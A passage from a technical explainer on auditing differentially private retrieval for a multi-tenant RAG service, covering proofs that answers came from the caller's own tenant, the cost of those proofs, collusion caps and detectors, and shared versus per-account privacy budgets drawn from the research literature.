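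### Proof that answers came from the caller's own tenant

If the attacker is at Birch or holds a resold account, only the fourth fact matters to Acme. Enforcing the tenant check on the server prevents the leak, and the proof gives customers evidence that the check worked. If a RAG service had a cross-tenant fault like Asana's, the provider could not produce valid proofs for the affected queries.

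The proof doesn't show that an account belongs to the right tenant or that the committed index holds the right documents. For example, it would not reveal that someone had filed Acme's memo in Birch's index before the window opened.

Burnat expects the verifier to check only a random sample of the proofs. If a share β of the records breaks the rules, a sample of s records includes at least one of them with probability

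`1 − (1 − β)^s`

About 1,400 records are enough to detect a violation rate of 1%, with a chance of about one in a million of missing it. The same sample is much worse at finding rare failures:

| Share of queries that break the rules | Chance that 1,400 records reveal it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4% |

This is a serious weakness in detecting routing faults. If Birch sends one in 10,000 of the service's queries and all of Birch's queries go to Acme's index, the verifier will probably miss the fault. Sampling a few records from every tenant would reveal it immediately, because every Birch record would be wrong.

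### The cost of the proofs

Checking a proof takes about 8 milliseconds, so a verifier could check all 100,000 queries that ten accounts may send in about 13 minutes. Making the proofs takes much longer. Burnat estimates 8.8 seconds per query for an index of 100,000 documents and 88 seconds for a million. At the smaller size, the proofs for 100,000 queries would take about ten days on one machine. The provider has to make a proof for every query, whether or not the verifier checks it, so checking only a sample saves none of this work. These figures come from a model that counts the steps in a proof and allows about a microsecond for each, not from measurements of a working system.

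*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) reports much shorter times for proofs of ordinary vector search. Producing a proof took 0.8 seconds for an index of a million vectors and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. A client could check the proof for the million-vector index in 40 milliseconds. The search examines only a small part of the index, and the work for each proof grows with the size of that part. A differentially private search can't skip the rest of the index, because it must add noise to every document's score. A service that adds no noise could still use the method to prove that it searched the committed index, which is what Acme needs against outsiders.

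Providers could also make proofs only on request. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search service that commits to each version of its store and produces a proof only when someone challenges a result. If Burnat's protocol worked this way, the verifier could pick 1,400 entries from the finished ledger, and the provider would spend about three and a half hours on proofs instead of ten days. The provider couldn't change its results in the meantime, because the ledger would already contain codes for them.

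In Burnat's protocol, the provider commits to the index before the window opens, so a document that Acme uploads later can't appear in a proven result until the next window. Committing to versions might also avoid this delay. Shorter windows would reduce it but give an attacker a fresh allowance more often.

### The cap on colluding insiders

Proving that a query belongs to the right tenant doesn't protect Acme from its own staff, whose queries are supposed to reach Acme's index. Against staff, the guarantee depends on the cap, and the verifier relies on the detector to flag any group of colluding accounts that exceeds it.

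Burnat tested the detector on 30 simulated accounts with 100 queries each. The detector linked queries whose vectors had a similarity of at least 0.80, then looked for groups of different accounts among the linked queries. The coalitions had 2, 5, 10 or 20 accounts, which sent identical probes, slightly altered probes or probes drawn from five paraphrases. The detector found the exact size of the coalition in all 2,400 trials. In trials without a coalition, it raised a false alarm 4% of the time.

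The honest accounts in this test sent random vectors, which are rarely similar, but real colleagues often ask the same question. If 300 Acme employees ask how to book leave, the detector would probably report a coalition of 300. The provider would then fail the audit unless it had declared a cap of at least 300. At ε = 1, a cap that high raises the certified joint ε above 17.

Burnat acknowledges that colluders can evade the detector by varying their queries, and this may take only a few more accounts. Suppose each account adds different, unrelated text to its copy of the memo, so that its probe has a similarity of 0.87 to the memo. If the probes resemble each other only because they share the memo, any two have a similarity of about 0.87², or 0.76, which is below the detector's threshold. The averaging attack loses 13% of its signal, so about 13 accounts can achieve what ten could without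 the added text, provided they find wordings that produce suitable vectors. Lowering the threshold to catch them would not work, because at 0.75 the detector raised false alarms in 60% of the trials without a coalition, even though the queries were random.

A provider can also choose an unrealistic cap. According to Burnat, a declared cap of one account passes trivially, and the audit then certifies only the old per-account figure. The audit would fail if the detector grouped two accounts, but a careful coalition can prevent that. A provider has a reason to declare a low cap because it produces a better-looking bound, so Burnat suggests that regulators or industry groups set a minimum. A coalition of insiders can't have more members than Acme has accounts, but with 1,000 accounts and ε = 1, the leading term is already 32.

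Even a correct cap covers only the choice of documents. The language model reads those documents again to write its answer, and the protocol doesn't limit what the answer reveals. Other proof systems can show that a particular model produced an answer, and Avramov and colleagues suggest combining them with proofs of retrieval. The combination would confirm that the model ran correctly, but the model could still quote the memo. The audit also doesn't cover leaks through shared caches and GPUs.

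### Smaller budgets for each account, or one for the whole tenant

A provider can avoid detecting coalitions by setting the budgets low enough that a coalition stays within a chosen limit. For a coalition of k accounts and a target joint ε, Burnat gives each account

`ε = ε_target / √k`

With a target of 1, each account's limit is 0.32 for a cap of ten accounts and 0.03 for a cap of 1,000. To meet this limit for a cap of k accounts, the provider can multiply the noise by √k, or keep the noise the same and divide each account's query allowance by k. The rule treats all accounts equally, but it worsens the service for every honest employee even if no coalition exists. A coalition larger than the cap still exceeds the target.

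Alternatively, all of a tenant's accounts can share one budget. The next table compares these rules, assuming Acme has 1,000 employees and the service adds the minimum noise for ε = 1 over 10,000 queries. That much noise makes the search useless, so the table doesn't describe practical services.

| Rule | Query allowance | Joint ε if ten collude | Joint ε if all 1,000 collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 for each account | 10,000 each | 3.5 | 63 |
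| Allowance reduced for a cap of ten | 1,000 each | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| One budget of ε = 1 for Acme | 10,000 in total | At most 1.0 | At most 1.0 |

The bound for the shared budget doesn't depend on k, so the provider needs neither a cap nor a detector. However, the budget limits employees to an average of ten queries each. It is still more flexible than 1,000 separate allowances of ten, because busy employees can use the queries that others don't.

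In *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) consider a single shared privacy budget safer than separate ones, because the guarantee holds even if the users pool everything they learn. But they expect many independent groups to use up a reasonable shared budget very quickly. In that case, they suggest separate budgets for groups that have no need to communicate, with contracts that forbid them to share results. Separate budgets suit research teams at different universities better than two colleagues in one office. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a system that gives every analyst a separate, equal budget and refuses further queries once it is used up.

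A shared budget can also limit outsiders if the service charges each query to the index it searches. Suppose a fault sends Birch's queries to Acme's index. Acme's limit still holds, as long as the fault doesn't also bypass the noise or the counting, but Birch could use up the budget that Acme's staff need. If the service instead charges each query to the caller's tenant, those queries use up Birch's budget, and the leakage about Acme can exceed Acme's limit.

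One employee can also exhaust a shared limit, by accident or on purpose. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a planned web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. Each browser limits how much it reveals about its user, but an attacker can register many web domains to exhaust that limit. The system sets quotas for the sites that show advertisements and the sites where people buy things, and restricts how many quotas a single user action can activate. The harm an attacker can do therefore depends on the number of real user actions, not the number of fake domains. The draft standard has adopted this design.

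Insiders can't create new accounts as easily as an attacker can register domains, so a quota for each employee may be enough. If no employee may use more than 1% of Acme's budget, exhausting it takes at least 100 accounts.

Tholoniat and colleagues also prove that separate budgets can fail even if nobody colludes, because new data may depend on what other users have learned. For example, a director finds the closure memo through a search and then writes a note that enters the index. An engineer's later results may reflect both people's searches, but the engineer's budget counts only the engineer's own. Adding a shared limit to separate budgets can also break their guarantees. One likely reason is that a refused query reveals that others have used up the shared limit, and what they asked may have depended on the data. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the joint guarantee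 and treating individual budgets as practical restrictions.

### Dividing a budget fairly among analysts

Database researchers have studied how several analysts can share one privacy budget fairly. Pujol, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy*, give each analyst a share of a total ε and answer everyone's questions in one release. The total limits the leakage even if all the analysts collude. They require that each analyst's answers be at least as accurate as if that analyst had used their share alone, and that a new analyst who brings a share not make anyone else's answers worse.

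Pujol and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob want the number of Covid deaths in each of 11 age groups, while Carol wants only the total. Answering all three analysts' queries together reduces the expected error for Alice and Bob from 198 to 22 but raises Carol's from 18 to 22, so Carol would be better off alone. Pujol and colleagues designed methods that avoid such losses. For k analysts, the error can be up to √k times smaller than with separate privacy budgets.

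These methods need all the questions in advance, but Acme's employees ask theirs one at a time. An employee who searches early can use up the budget that a colleague needs later. *Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy for Online Query Answering* (Pujol, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limits how many questions any method can answer if it guarantees each analyst at least the benefit of their own share. A method can avoid the limit by choosing at random whose question to answer next. That might work for statistical reports, but an employee using a search box expects an immediate answer.

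Zhang and He assume that analysts are forbidden to share results, and try to limit the privacy loss if some share them anyway. A coalition's joint ε can't be lower than its largest individual budget, and with independent noise it can be as high as the sum of its members' budgets. Zhang and He's method correlates the noise by giving each analyst a noisier copy of one summary, which keeps the joint ε at the largest individual budget. If Alice has ε = 0.5 for a table and Bob has 0.3, together they are limited to 0.5 instead of 0.8.

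This design also lets an administrator give more trusted people larger budgets. At Acme, a director with the highest privilege level could have the full budget and an engineer half of it, and together they would still stay within the total. In a test with six analysts, the system answered about two to four times as many queries as a version with independent noise. Assuming that only a few analysts collude doesn't improve the worst-case bound, because one of them may have the largest budget. But an administrator who knows that two groups can't collude can give each group a full budget.

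The method still doesn't suit free-text search. In *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to other kinds of noise and keep each analyst's answer close to the best accuracy their budget allows. They also prove that the idea can't work for discrete Gaussian noise, a version of the bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Burnat's audit generates its noise with a discrete Gaussian sampler, so a provider combining the two would probably have to prove a different kind of noise.
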